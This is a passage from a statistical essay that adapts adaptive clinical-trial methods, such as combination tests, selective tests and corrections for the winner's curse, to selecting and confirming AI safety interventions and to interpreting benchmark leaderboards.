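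Safety interventions may differ much less. For example, failure rates of 10% and 7% differ by about a tenth of the standard deviation between individual results. If t/s is 0.1 and there are 500 automatic scores and 25 human grades, the proxy alone is better when ρ_E exceeds 0.49, again assuming no correlation within each model's answers. If that correlation is 0.9, the threshold rises to 0.79. An imperfect proxy can therefore be the better choice when human grades are scarce and the candidates are similar.

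Kunz and colleagues suggest letting the first-stage data decide between the methods. The researchers apply both, and if they pick different treatments, use the one with the higher estimated chance of making its own selection. In simulations, this usually had about as much power as the better of the two methods, and sometimes more. It doesn't affect the error rate if the final analysis keeps first-stage patients in the first stage and uses a closed combination test. (Stallard's original analysis pools the data and can make too many false claims if researchers depart from its selection rule, as Stallard, Kunz and colleagues (2015) showed in *Flexible selection of a single treatment incorporating short‐term endpoint information*.)

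Adding a few final outcomes to the early results can make the choice of dose more reliable. In a blood pressure trial with four doses, dose 2 had lowered pressure by 3.4 mmHg more than placebo after four weeks, and dose 3 by 3.8. After eight weeks, the differences were 0.6 and 3.9. Kunz and colleagues took these as the true effects and imagined choosing a dose when 45 patients per group had four-week results and ten of those 45 also had eight-week results. Using both sets of results instead of the four-week results alone would raise the chance of picking dose 3 from 47% to 72% and lower the chance of picking dose 2 from 34% to 7%.

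### The INHANCE trial

The Novartis trial described earlier, which divided alpha by four, was INHANCE, a study of the inhaled drug indacaterol for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. *Integrating indacaterol dose selection in a clinical study in COPD* (Barnes, Pocock and colleagues, 2010) reports that the trial's first stage compared daily doses of 75, 150, 300 and 600 micrograms with placebo and two existing drugs, formoterol and tiotropium. The committee chose doses mainly on lung function after two weeks, whereas the primary outcome was lung function after 12 weeks. Treatment in the second stage lasted 26 weeks.

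The committee's guidelines called for the lowest dose that passed two thresholds, plus the next dose up. Both thresholds used FEV₁, the amount of air a patient can force out in one second. To match the better of the two existing drugs, a dose of indacaterol had to improve FEV₁ over placebo by at least 140 mL just before the next dose (trough FEV₁) and by at least 220 mL one to four hours after a dose. The four doses improved trough FEV₁ by 150, 180, 210 and 200 mL, so all passed the first threshold. The 150-microgram dose was the lowest to pass both, so the committee kept it and the 300-microgram dose.

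*Clinical trial design in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease* reports that patients on the chosen doses continued into the second stage alongside new recruits. Some patients therefore contributed data to both the choice of doses and the final result. Dividing alpha by four accounts for this overlap without a combination test, because the Bonferroni bound allows for all four doses, whichever two the committee chooses.

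After 12 weeks, both indacaterol doses had improved trough FEV₁ by 180 mL more than placebo, compared with 140 mL for tiotropium (Lawrence, 2016, *Using a DMC for dose selection in a phase IIb/III adaptive design*). *Characterization of the bronchodilatory dose response to indacaterol* reports that the improvements over placebo were statistically significant up to 26 weeks.

INHANCE shows that a large trial can choose doses using an early outcome and confirm them using a later one, but it was an easy test for a proxy because the two outcomes were the same measurement taken ten weeks apart. An automatic grader may reward something quite different from what people value. The closest AI equivalent to INHANCE's early outcome might be a shortened version of the final evaluation with the same scoring. The trial also dropped the 75- and 600-microgram doses after the first stage, so its 12-week results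 can't show whether the committee chose the best two doses.

Friede and colleagues later based a simulation on INHANCE, with a final outcome less closely related to early lung function, the percentage of days with poor disease control. They assumed effects of 0.68 to 0.95 standard deviations on early lung function, but only 0.13 to 0.23 on the final outcome. With 1,400 patients, power was highest when the first stage had about 50 patients per group, roughly half as many as in the real trial. If a proxy responds this strongly and ranks the candidates correctly, a developer can choose an intervention after a small first stage and keep most of the budget for measuring the confirmatory outcome.

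## Which methods fail if the selection rule was not fixed in advance?

Suppose the developer listed A, B and C beforehand and has not changed them, but never wrote down how to choose among them. A test on fresh data and a combination test both stay valid, because their proofs hold for any selection rule. Methods that pool the data from both stages and set their cutoff for one particular way of choosing are more likely to fail, though even these tolerate more departures from that way of choosing than one might expect.

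### Pooling both stages

Thall, Simon and Ellenberg proposed the basic design in *Two stage selection and testing designs* (1988). The trial compares several treatments, and only the best performer continues to a second stage against the control. In the version for normally distributed outcomes that Hampson and Jennison describe, the final test uses the same weighted sum as the inverse-normal rule, w₁z₁ + w₂z₂, but compares it with a single cutoff instead of testing every intersection. The correction for having several candidates goes into the cutoff, c, which satisfies

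P(w₁M + w₂Z ≥ c) = α

Here M is the highest first-stage score when all the candidates are useless, and Z is an ordinary second-stage score. For three candidates sharing a baseline, c is close to 1.96 if nearly all the data come from the second stage, and close to 2.35 if nearly all come from the first. With two equal stages, c is 2.28, so A passes with its pooled z of 2.83.

Stallard and Todd (2003), in *Sequential designs for phase III clinical trials incorporating treatment selection*, extended the design to group-sequential trials, which examine the data several times and can stop early. With two analyses, their method reduces to the earlier one, the weighted average with a raised cutoff that did well in Hampson and Jennison's comparison of methods.

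### Sending a weaker candidate forward

The cutoff of 2.28 assumes that the highest-scoring candidate continues, but the developer might prefer B because A is slow, or C because it is cheap. The table shows the second-stage result each candidate would then need, and how often an ineffective candidate would reach it.

| Candidate sent forward | First-stage z | Second-stage z needed | Chance of passing if useless |
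|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.10 | 1.12 | 13% |
| B | 1.40 | 1.82 | 3.4% |
| C | 0.30 | 2.92 | 0.2% |

Picking A gives a false claim its best chance, and the same is true of the highest scorer whatever the scores are. If all the candidates are useless, then for any selection rule

P(false claim) = E[P(chosen candidate passes | first-stage data)] ≤ E[maxᵢ P(candidate i passes | first-stage data)]

The right-hand side is the error rate of a developer who always picks the highest score, and the cutoff holds that rate at α. Any other choice has an error rate no higher than α because, as Stallard writes in *Decision making in phase II/III trials using early endpoint data*, any one treatment's statistic is "stochastically no larger" than the maximum.

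This is a worst-case argument about how often someone who wants a false claim could get one. Stallard and colleagues extend it to searches in which some candidates work. Someone seeking a false claim would then have to choose among the candidates that don't work, which leaves fewer lucky scores to exploit. Candidates worse than the baseline are also less likely to pass than those equal to it. The error rate is therefore highest when every candidate is exactly as good as the baseline, which the cutoff already covers.

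Stallard and colleagues also let the choice depend on extra measurements from patients whose final outcomes are already known, and on data from outside the trial. The extra measurements add no information about the test result beyond what the final outcomes provide. By the same reasoning, a developer could read transcripts of answers that people have already graded, or consult earlier experiments on other models.

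The 2.28 cutoff is valid only if a single candidate continues. If the developer kept all three to the end and tested each at 2.28, the chance of a false claim would be about 3.0% instead of 2.5%. A developer who wants to decide later how many to keep needs the full Dunnett cutoff of 2.35, or a combination test.

### Early readings on unfinished patients

The argument fails when the choice uses early readings from patients whose final outcomes will count later. Stallard and colleagues studied this in simulated trials of three treatments and a control, at an alpha of 0.025. When the treatment was chosen, 40 patients per group had final outcomes and another 60 had only early readings. The chosen treatment and the control each eventually had 200 patients, including the first 100, and the final test pooled all of their final outcomes.

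Stallard and Todd's cutoff for this trial is 2.19. It allows for luck in the 40 final outcomes, but not for luck in the early readings, which also help predict the next 60. If the patients who haven't finished a treatment happen to be doing unusually well, their final outcomes will probably be good too, even if the treatment is useless.

The selection rule that produces the most false claims picks the treatment with the highest value of

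Dᵢ + ρ(σ/σ₀) × ((N₁ − n₁)/n₁) × Lᵢ

Dᵢ is treatment i's average advantage over the control among the n₁ patients with final outcomes, and N₁ is the number with early readings. The correlation between a patient's early and final outcomes is ρ, and σ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the final and early outcomes. Lᵢ measures luck among the patients with only early readings, and equals their average early advantage over the control minus the treatment's true early effect. With a correlation of 0.9 and equal standard deviations, the expression is Dᵢ + 1.35Lᵢ.

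Nobody can follow this rule exactly, because the true early effects are unknown. But a researcher with good estimates from previous studies could come close, perhaps without meaning to. A method that permits any choice therefore needs a cutoff that accounts for this rule.

Stallard and colleagues find the new cutoff by calculating how much of the final result the chooser can predict. Each of the 40 final outcomes counts as one patient, and each of the 60 early readings counts as ρ² of a patient. With a correlation ρ of 0.9, the total is 40 + 60 × 0.81, or about 89 of the 200 patients.

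| Correlation between early and final outcomes | Highest error rate with a cutoff of 2.19 | Cutoff that permits any choice | Power with that cutoff | Power of the combination test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% | 2.19 | 78.3% | 76.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 2.22 | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 2.24 | 81.2% | 80.1% |
| 0.9 | 3.0% | 2.27 | 83.6% | 82.7% |

Power here is the chance of selecting and confirming the one treatment that works, whose effect is a third of a standard deviation. At a correlation of 0.9, the worst selection rule raises the error rate to 2.98% with the old cutoff. The new cutoff of 2.27 lowers it to 2.45%.

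The inflation is modest, at about one extra false claim in every 200 searches in which nothing works, and it gets that high only if the developer makes the worst possible choice every time. The developer in the earlier example, who chose by an automatic grader and then treated the same answers as new data, did much worse, at 5.2%, because they made no correction. A cutoff of 2.19 already prevents most of the extra false claims.

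Letting researchers choose any treatment also lowers power only slightly. Stallard's 2010 method picks the treatment with the highest estimate from both outcomes together, and its cutoff is 2.25 at a correlation of 0.9. Raising the cutoff to 2.27 to permit any choice lowers power from 83.9% to 83.6% in Stallard's simulations. If researchers keep the 2010 cutoffs but depart from the rule, the error rate reaches at most about 2.7% at the correlations studied.

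Stallard and colleagues illustrate the choice with simulated data for an Alzheimer's trial of three doses of galantamine. The final outcome is the change in a cognitive score after six months, and the early outcome is the change after three months. Among the 40 patients per group with six-month results, the 32 mg dose looked best, with an advantage over placebo of 4.86 points, compared with 3.88 for 24 mg. But the other 60 patients on 32 mg had poor three-month results. Including the three-month results lowered the estimate for 32 mg to 3.77 and raised the estimate for 24 mg to 3.96, which reversed the choice. The z cutoff would be 2.19 for a choice based on six-month results alone, 2.23 for Stallard's 2010 rule and 2.25 for an unrestricted choice. The 24 mg dose had a final z of 6.60, above all three cutoffs, so the choice of cutoff didn't affect the result in this example.

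The new cutoff is slightly less reliable in small trials, where researchers estimate the correlation and standard deviations from little data. With 50 patients per group at the end of the trial, the error rate reached about 2.65%.

A developer would face the same problem if an automatic grader had scored 100 answers from each candidate, people had graded only 40 of each 100 before the choice, and the final test included later human grades of the other 60. The developer could use the higher cutoff or switch to a combination test. They could also leave the 60 answers out of the final test, which would make the grader's scores on them harmless outside information.

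### Changing the sample size as well

The error rate can rise further if the developer also decides how much more data to collect after seeing the first-stage scores, then runs the originally planned test. In *Maximum type 1 error rate inflation in multiarmed clinical trials*, Graf, Bauer and colleagues (2014) calculated the worst case for trials that take the best performer forward and use Dunnett's cutoff on the pooled data. With three treatments and an alpha of 0.025, the error rate can reach 4.8% if the treatment and control groups have to grow by the same factor, and 8.5% if researchers can change the two group sizes separately. With two treatments, the figures are 5.2% and 8.9%.

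Suppose a candidate has a first-stage z of T and the second stage is r times as large as the first. To reach a pooled cutoff of c, it needs a second-stage z of

(c√(1 + r) − T) / √r

With Dunnett's cutoff of 2.35 and equal stages, A needs a second-stage z-score of 1.22, which a useless candidate would reach 11% of the time. If the second stage is only a quarter as large as the first, A needs 1.05, and the chance rises to 15%. A is already close to the cutoff, and a small second stage dilutes its lucky start less. C benefits from a large second stage instead, because one 60 times as large as the first would outweigh its poor start and raise its chance from 0.1% to 1.0%. Always picking the most favorable size after the first stage therefore raises the chance of passing a little for almost every first-stage result.

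A researcher who can change each group's sample size separately can also exploit a baseline that scored badly by chance. They can collect much more data on the candidate and none on the baseline, so that no new data corrects the baseline's score. An AI developer could do this accidentally by reusing an old baseline score and running only the new candidate on more prompts.

These figures are upper limits that no real trial would reach. Graf and colleagues point out that the worst strategy sometimes requires an infinite second stage and, when group sizes can change separately, knowledge of the true average outcome. Binding limits on the sample size can remove the inflation. With three treatments, Dunnett's cutoff remains safe if both groups grow equally and the second stage is one to four times as large as the first, or if the control group's second stage matches its first and only the treatment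 group's can be larger. But if researchers may also stop early and claim success at the same cutoff, some inflation always remains.

Enlarging the second stage only after a promising result is also safe. *Sample size re-assessment leading to a raised sample size* cites a proof that this holds when the first-stage result gives at least a 50% chance of success, assuming the effect seen so far is real, and shows that a weaker condition is enough. With a cutoff of 2.35 and equal planned stages, a first-stage z of 1.66 or more meets the 50% condition. A qualifies, and if it were useless, making its second stage four times as large would lower its chance of passing from 11% to about 6%.

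*Maximum type I error rate inflation from sample size reassessment* (Żebrowska, Posch and Magirr, 2015) shows that researchers who adjust the sample size without seeing which group received the treatment can still inflate the error rate if the treatment affects a secondary outcome but not the primary one. The inflation grows with the size of that effect and with the correlation between the two outcomes. Similarly, a filter that adds recognizable warnings could reveal which model wrote each answer, so blind grading can't be relied on to make an improvised sample size safe.

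Some cutoffs are also valid only if the trial follows its stopping rule. Hampson and Jennison's migraine trial ends after the first stage if no dose has done better than placebo. When all five doses are ineffective, this happens one time in six, so a final test on second-stage data alone can use a cutoff of 1.88 instead of 1.96. If the sponsor used that cutoff but never stopped early, the error rate would be 3.0% instead of 2.5%.

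In AI evaluations, improvised sample sizes are probably a bigger danger than improvised choices, because running another 500 prompts may take an afternoon, whereas recruiting more patients takes months and a protocol amendment. A developer who wants the freedom to change the sample size partway through should use a combination test. Graf and colleagues give the same advice, because protecting an ordinary test against the worst case requires a larger sample. A trial with two treatments, early success allowed and a second stage at most twice the size of the first would have to lower alpha from 0.025 to 0.013, and would then need about 20% more patients per group for 80% power.

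### What each method requires

The table below compares the methods at an alpha of 0.025. It includes selective tests, which correct for the exact rule that picked the candidate, so they need a rule that can be rerun. None of the methods that use first-stage scores as evidence covers a candidate invented in response to those scores.

| Method | What the developer must fix | What stays open | What happens if the developer breaks the requirement |
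|---|---|---|---|
| Test on fresh data only | The final test, before the fresh data arrive | Which candidate continues, and the size of the second stage | Treating the answers behind the choice as fresh gives 5.2% in the earlier example |
| Pooled data with Dunnett's cutoff for all the original candidates | The list of candidates and the sample sizes | Which candidates continue, and how many | Free changes in sample size give up to 8.5% when one of three continues |
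| Stallard and Todd's cutoff | One candidate continues, the sample sizes, and a choice that ignores early readings on unfinished units | Which candidate continues | Using those early readings gives up to 3.0% in the simulated trial |
| Stallard's 2010 cutoff | One candidate continues, the sample sizes, and a choice by the highest combined estimate | Nothing about the choice | Other choices give up to about 2.7% in the simulated trial |
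| Flexible cutoff from Stallard and colleagues | One candidate continues, and the sample sizes | Which candidate continues, with early readings allowed | Keeping several candidates can push the error rate above alpha |
| Closed combination test | The list of candidates, the first-stage tests, the formula and its weights, and which units belong to each stage | Which candidates continue, how many, and the size of the second stage | Choosing the weights afterward gives 6.2% for a single useless candidate |
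| Adaptive Dunnett test | The original plan and the ratio of candidate to baseline data | Which candidates continue, and how many | The conditional error is wrong, so the guarantee lapses |
| Selective test | A selection rule that someone can run again | What the rule is | Nobody can calculate a valid p-value |

*Adaptive two-stage seamless sequential design for clinical trials* (2024) proposes another sequential test that needs no fixed selection rule and lets investigators choose based on efficacy, safety or a surrogate outcome.

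Even when a method doesn't need a selection rule, the developer needs one to calculate the chance of success. Suppose A would average a z of 2 in the first stage, and B and C are useless. Choosing the highest score picks A 96% of the time. If the second stage is large enough to confirm A in 90% of the cases where it is picked, the overall chance of success is 86%. But if the developer also weighs speed and cost, and would pick A only 60% of the time, the chance falls to 54%, and a larger second stage could not raise it above 60%. A developer who hasn't written down how the choice will be made can't tell which case applies, and may run a large second stage when a better first stage would have helped more.

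The rule only has to be precise enough to simulate. Friede and colleagues describe a rule that keeps every candidate whose score is within a set margin of the best. In the running example, a margin of 1 would keep A and B and drop C. Because the number of survivors depends on the scores, this rule doesn't suit Stallard and Todd's method, but it works with a combination test. The developer can simulate several margins before the search begins and pick the one with the highest power. If A later turns out to be too slow to deploy, the developer can still override the rule without invalidating the combination test, though the calculated power no longer applies.

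## What can be claimed about the intervention that was chosen?

A closed combination test keeps the false-claim rate below alpha across all the searches a developer might run, including those that would have ended with a different candidate. Once the developer has picked candidate A, they may care more about how often the method makes a false claim when they pick A. The selection-conditional error is the false-claim rate among only the repetitions in which the developer chooses the same candidate or set of candidates.

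Gao and colleagues show how the two rates are related:

FWER = Σ P(S = s) × FWER(s)

Here FWER is the ordinary familywise error rate, S is the set of candidates the developer chooses, and FWER(s) is the conditional rate, the chance of at least one false claim when that set is s. The ordinary rate is the average of the conditional rates, weighted by how often the developer makes each choice. Suppose a method has a conditional rate of 0.04 for a choice the developer makes 99% of the time and 0.50 for a choice they make 1% of the time. The average is 0.99 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.0446, so the method meets a 5% limit even though it makes a false claim half the time after the rare choice. If every conditional rate is at most alpha, the ordinary rate is too.

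The probability that a particular claim is false also depends on how often interventions work, so neither rate gives that probability. The selection-conditional error also differs from the conditional error function of a combination test, which is the error still allowed given one exact set of first-stage scores.

### A simulated trial with five treatments

Gao and colleagues designed the five-treatment simulation described earlier to compare the two rates. Each group has 100 people per stage, alpha is 0.05, and the one treatment that works improves the outcome by a quarter of a standard deviation.

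| Measure | Closed combination test | Selective test | Second-stage data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in all runs | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| False claims when the trial picks a treatment with no effect | 9.4% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| False claims when the trial picks the harmful treatment | 7.3% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Power when the trial picks the treatment that works | 68% | 71% | 55% |

The combination test produces few false claims overall because the trial picks the working treatment 89% of the time. But when the trial picks a treatment that does nothing, the test's false positive rate is nearly twice alpha.

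A useless treatment has to be unusually lucky to beat one that works. If all five treatments were useless, the winner's first-stage z would average about 0.8, and the correction for five treatments is designed for that amount of luck. A useless treatment that beats the working one has an average first-stage z of about 1.2, and this larger advantage carries over into the final test.

The same thing can happen with three candidates and an alpha of 0.025. Suppose A works well enough to average a z of 2 in the first stage, and B and C are useless. B or C will have the highest score in about 4% of searches. In those searches, a combination test with equal stages and Dunnett's correction would wrongly pass that candidate about 7% of the time, so only about 0.3% of all searches would end in a false claim.

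Taking more treatments forward reduces the problem in this simulation. When the two best continue, neither has an effect in 1.6% of runs, and the combination test's error rate in those runs is 6.8%. If one works and the other has no effect, the error rate is 4.7%.

### How a selective test works

A selective test uses the first-stage data as evidence but compares A's result only with results that would also have led the developer to pick A. In the version they use, Gao and colleagues start with the chosen candidate's pooled score, W = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, which is 2.83 for A.

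The next step is to find how low W could have been with A still winning the first stage. To do this, the developer removes from every first-stage score the part that moves with W:

Qₖ = z₁ₖ − aₖW

With equal groups and a shared baseline, aₖ is 1/√2 for the chosen candidate and half that for the others. These values make each Qₖ independent of W, so the developer can hold them fixed while imagining a different W. For A, B and C they are 0.10, 0.40 and −0.70. A beats every other candidate only if W is above

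L = 2√2 × (largest Q among the other candidates − Q for the chosen one)

Here L is 2√2 × (0.40 − 0.10), or 0.85. If A were useless, W would follow a standard normal distribution with everything below 0.85 cut off. The selective p-value is therefore

[1 − Φ(2.83)] / [1 − Φ(0.85)] = 0.0023 / 0.198 = 0.012

This is below 0.025, so A passes.

The result depends heavily on how close the first stage was. The table below keeps A's and C's scores the same and changes only B's. The combination test uses Bonferroni's correction, as before.

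| B's first-stage z | Selective p for A | Combination test p for A | Fresh-data p for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.029 |
| 1.40 | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.029 |
| 2.05 | 0.65 | 0.007 | 0.029 |

When A wins by a wide margin, the selective test needs almost no correction and gives stronger evidence than the combination test. This helps explain its higher power in the simulation, where the treatment that works usually wins by a wide margin. The advantage was larger when two treatments continued: the selective test had 66% power, compared with 58% for the combination test and 44% for second-stage data alone.

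When A barely beats B, the selective test can be almost useless. With B at 2.05, L, the lowest pooled score that could have led to A's selection, rises to 2.69, which is only just below A's pooled score of 2.83. Part of the problem is that this version of the test also holds the difference between A's two scores fixed, which isn't necessary. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that conditioning on more information than the selection depended on can reduce power, and they mention randomized selection as one remedy. For example, a developer could add random noise to the first-stage scores before picking the highest. This leaves more information for the final test but makes a poor choice slightly more likely.

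### Why the rule has to be reproducible

To calculate L, the developer has to know which candidate they would have picked if the scores had been different. Suppose A runs much faster than the others, and the developer had decided beforehand to pick it unless another candidate beat it by more than 0.5. The scores and the choice would be the same as before, but the developer would have picked A even with a pooled score as low as −0.57, so its selective p-value would be 0.003 instead of 0.012.

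A developer who picked A after reading some transcripts and talking to colleagues can't say where the cutoff was. Written reasons for the choice don't help, because they don't show what the same people would have done with other data. Gao and colleagues allow the rule to include randomness or human deliberation, but only if the analysis models it.

Some selective tests apply the selection rule thousands of times. Gao and colleagues describe a method that Sato and others published in 2026 for trials that choose a treatment on a short-term yes-or-no outcome and then test survival. Its first-stage p-value comes from a randomization test, which reassigns the treatment labels, reapplies the rule each time and conditions on the same selection. The method then combines this p-value with independent second-stage evidence. Sato and others reported that it had more power than the combination test Friede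 and others proposed in 2011, although this result is specific to their design.

An AI developer could do something similar by shuffling which model gave which answer to each prompt, if a script chooses the intervention from the scores. An automated search could meet that condition more easily than a committee could. But if a language model chooses after reading the results, the developer would have to rerun that model on every shuffled dataset, with the same version and settings.

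### The case for each error rate

The ordinary error rate is the natural one for limiting how many false claims a research program produces. In the simulation above, the combination test led to a correct claim in 60% of runs and a false one in 1.0%, so about 1.6% of its claims were false, compared with about 1.0% for the fresh-data test and 0.8% for the selective test. A company that runs many similar searches would make few false claims with any of the three tests. Controlling only the average error rate also lets the developer choose an intervention by judgment, which matters when one has side effects that nobody anticipated. Goeman and Solari have shown that for inference about the whole family of hypotheses, a well-designed unconditional method can outperform a conditional one.

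The case for the conditional rate is stronger when people must decide about one particular intervention. If they are deciding whether to deploy A, it doesn't help them that the developer would usually have picked something better. The average could also hide a very weak test for a candidate that rarely wins, as in the example with error rates of 0.04 and 0.50. The conditional rate also fits the intuition that people should suspect luck more when a candidate nobody expected to do well wins the first stage than when the favorite wins. Gao and colleagues think the conditional rate is often more relevant to the final decision, but they present this as their own position and call for more debate.

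For AI safety, the conditional rate seems the better standard for a claim that will be used to support deploying a specific intervention. The ordinary rate seems adequate for deciding which interventions deserve further work. A test on fresh data controls both rates no matter how the developer chose the intervention, so the choice between them matters only if the developer also wants to count first-stage scores as evidence.

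### What regulators ask for

Drug regulators have so far described the goal as controlling error across the whole trial. Gao and colleagues quote FDA's 2019 guidance on adaptive designs, which says that adjustments for repeated analyses keep the trial's overall error probability at 2.5%. The draft E20 guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) similarly describes the usual approach as limiting false conclusions of efficacy "within a trial". Neither document discusses selection-conditional error.

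The draft of E20 that FDA published says a sponsor should always describe the selection rule it expects to follow, but generally recommends analyses that remain valid if the sponsor departs from that rule. For example, a sponsor might plan to pick the more effective of two doses, then find that they work about equally well and that the higher dose has an unexpected safety problem. The plan should acknowledge that this could happen and list the factors that might justify a different choice. If the analysis is valid only when the sponsor follows the rule exactly, the protocol has to say so. Selective tests have this limitation, so the recommendation favors combination tests and tests on fresh data.

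The draft also says that sponsors should fully specify every candidate treatment effect they might test, generally limit the number of adaptations in a confirmatory trial, and not use an adaptive trial in place of a proper study of different doses. Differences in results between the stages should affect how people interpret the trial. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to investigate when A did much better before the choice than after it, even if A passed the combined test.

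ICH endorsed the E20 draft in June 2025 and had not finalized it a year later. *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (Eglovitch, 2026) doesn't list E20 among the guidelines that ICH adopted or reported progress on at its June 2026 assembly. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* lists the next assembly as scheduled for November 2026, so ICH may have adopted E20 by now.

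### How much the winner's score overstates its effect

Even when A works, its first-stage score probably exaggerates how well. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If K candidates have the same true effect, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors of equal size, the highest estimate exceeds the truth on average by

K ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ᴷ⁻¹ dx

standard errors, where φ is the standard normal density and the integral runs over all values of x.

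| Number of equally good candidates | Average overstatement, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates. Collecting more data for each candidate reduces it in percentage points, because the standard error shrinks, but halving it takes four times as much data.

A shared baseline reduces the overstatement relative to the standard error, because picking the highest score doesn't select for errors in the baseline. For three equally good candidates and groups of equal size, the overstatement falls from 0.85 to 0.60 standard errors. In the earlier example with 500 prompts per model, the standard error was about 1.9 percentage points, so the winner's improvement would look about 1.1 points too large.

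The overstatement is smaller if one candidate is clearly better than the rest. If A has an average z of 2 and B and C have no effect, the winner's score is only about 0.1 standard errors too high on average, because A usually wins without luck.

FDA's draft points out that choosing by a proxy doesn't remove the bias. If an automatic grader's scores correlate at 0.7 with human grades of the same answers, choosing the best of three equally good candidates by those scores would inflate the winner's human grades by 0.7 × 0.60, or 0.42 standard errors.

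### Estimates and intervals for the chosen candidate

The simplest remedy is to report the second-stage estimate, which avoids this bias, but the developer has to report it whether or not A passes. Suppose A's true effect gives an average second-stage z of 1.5, and the developer publishes the estimate only if z exceeds 1.96. The published z would average about 2.6, which overstates the effect by about 74%.

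Another option is to pool both stages and subtract an estimate of the bias. Suppose each stage has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, so A's improvement is 4.0 points in the first stage and 3.6 in the second, for a pooled estimate of 3.8. If all three candidates are equally good, the pooled estimate is about 0.6 points too high, since only half the data influenced the choice, and the corrected estimate is 3.2. But if A's true z is 2 and the others have no effect, the correction is only about 0.1 points. The right correction depends on the true effects, which the developer doesn't know, so they have to estimate it from the same noisy scores. In its draft, FDA asks sponsors to assess both bias and variability, but expects little or no bias in the primary estimate.

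Confidence intervals also need a correction. Gao and colleagues point out that intervals, like tests, can be designed to have the right coverage either on average across selections or after each selection. Rosenblum (2013) worked on average coverage for trials that select a patient population, and Li and others (2026) developed intervals with exact coverage after each selection.

The table below gives 95% intervals for A in the running example.

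| Method | Estimate (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages, no correction | 3.8 | 1.2 to 6.4 |
| Second stage only | 3.6 | −0.1 to 7.3 |
| Both stages, Bonferroni correction for three candidates | 3.8 | 0.6 to 7.0 |
| Both stages, conditional on A having the highest score | 3.8 | 0.6 to 6.4 |

If all three candidates had continued, their Bonferroni intervals would be wide enough to cover all three true effects at once in at least 95% of searches. The chosen candidate's interval therefore covers its true effect at least as often, whatever rule the developer uses to choose, provided they keep to the planned sample sizes. The estimate at the center of the interval is still biased.

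The conditional interval contains every effect that the selective test wouldn't reject, and its estimate is the effect at which the selective p-value is 0.5. This estimate is barely lower than the pooled one because A won the first stage by a fairly wide margin. If B had scored 2.05, the lower end of the interval would have been below −30 points, which is useless in practice. Gao and colleagues note that conditional intervals can be unbounded.

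For most AI developers, the second-stage estimate and its ordinary interval are probably the best choice for the main claim. They are easy to explain and don't depend on the number of candidates or the selection rule. Developers can also report the pooled estimate if they correct it and the first stage measured the confirmatory outcome.

### The winner's curse on public leaderboards

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, found direct evidence of this bias in AI evaluation, though in capability benchmarks, not searches for safety interventions. They studied 14 public benchmarks that rank language models on programming, customer service, following instructions and other work, and estimated how much of the top score on each came from luck in which tasks the benchmark included.

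Their method is a form of bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing at random from the existing data. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, it works as follows:

1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and rank all the models on them.
2. Subtract the top model's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the drawn tasks.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
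4. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because a larger set of tasks leaves less room for luck.

The draws are smaller than the full benchmark to handle near ties. If two models are equally good, any difference between their observed scores is luck, but a bootstrap with 500 tasks would treat much of it as real. Smaller draws are noisy enough to reduce this problem. The method also keeps each task's results together for all the models, which accounts for their tendency to fail the same tasks.

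In a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified with 173 entries, two systems tied for first place with 79.2%. The correction lowered their scores by 0.9 points to 78.3%. If all 173 entries had been equally good and their errors independent, the expected overstatement would have been nearly 5 points. The overstatement is much smaller here because most entries score far below the leaders and the leaders' results on the same tasks are correlated.

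Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. It exceeded 1 point on seven benchmarks and 3 points on the two with only 50 tasks. This matters because new records are often narrow. During 2025 the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9 points that Xu and colleagues attribute to luck in the current leaders' scores.

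The ranking is uncertain too. Each of the two leaders came first in only about 30% of the random draws, and the third-placed system did so in 26%. Xu and colleagues put 13 systems in the top tier, a group whose plausible ranks all overlap. On 12 of the 14 benchmarks, the top tier contained more than one model.

They tested the correction by splitting each benchmark in half 200 times, ranking the models on one half and scoring the winner on the other. Averaged over the benchmarks, the size of the mean error in the winner's score fell from 2.38 points to 0.73. In simulated data based on SWE-bench Verified, where the true scores were known, the average overstatement fell from 1.41 points to 0.21. The correction therefore removes much but not all of the bias, and it can overcorrect when the true differences are about as large as the noise.

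Xu and colleagues recommend that developers claim a new record only if they lead by more than the estimated inflation. A smaller lead is weak evidence, but a larger one can still fail an ordinary significance test. The correction also covers only luck in the choice of tasks, not luck in the answers a model generates or bias from developers who submit repeatedly and learn from the scores.

### Evaluating the search instead of the winner

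If a developer plans to repeat the search for each new model, it is useful to ask how well the whole search process works, as well as how well A works. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) developed SIREN, a method for searches that try many prompts for the same language model. They distinguish the score of the prompt that happened to win from the performance to expect on new tasks after running the search and using the prompt it selects.

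SIREN starts after the search has produced a fixed shortlist of prompts. It takes evaluation questions that the search didn't use and randomly splits them in half. It uses scores on the first half to weight the prompts, giving higher weights to those with better scores, and then takes the weighted average of their scores on the second half. SIREN repeats this for ten splits and averages the results.

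Prompt k gets a softmax weight proportional to exp(sₖ/τ), where sₖ is its score and τ controls how strongly the weights favor the best prompts. Because the weights are smooth, a confidence interval can include the uncertainty about which prompt is best. In a simulation, nominal 95% intervals covered the true value only 89.8% of the time when the method picked the top prompt in each split and two prompts were nearly tied. With softmax weights, coverage stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

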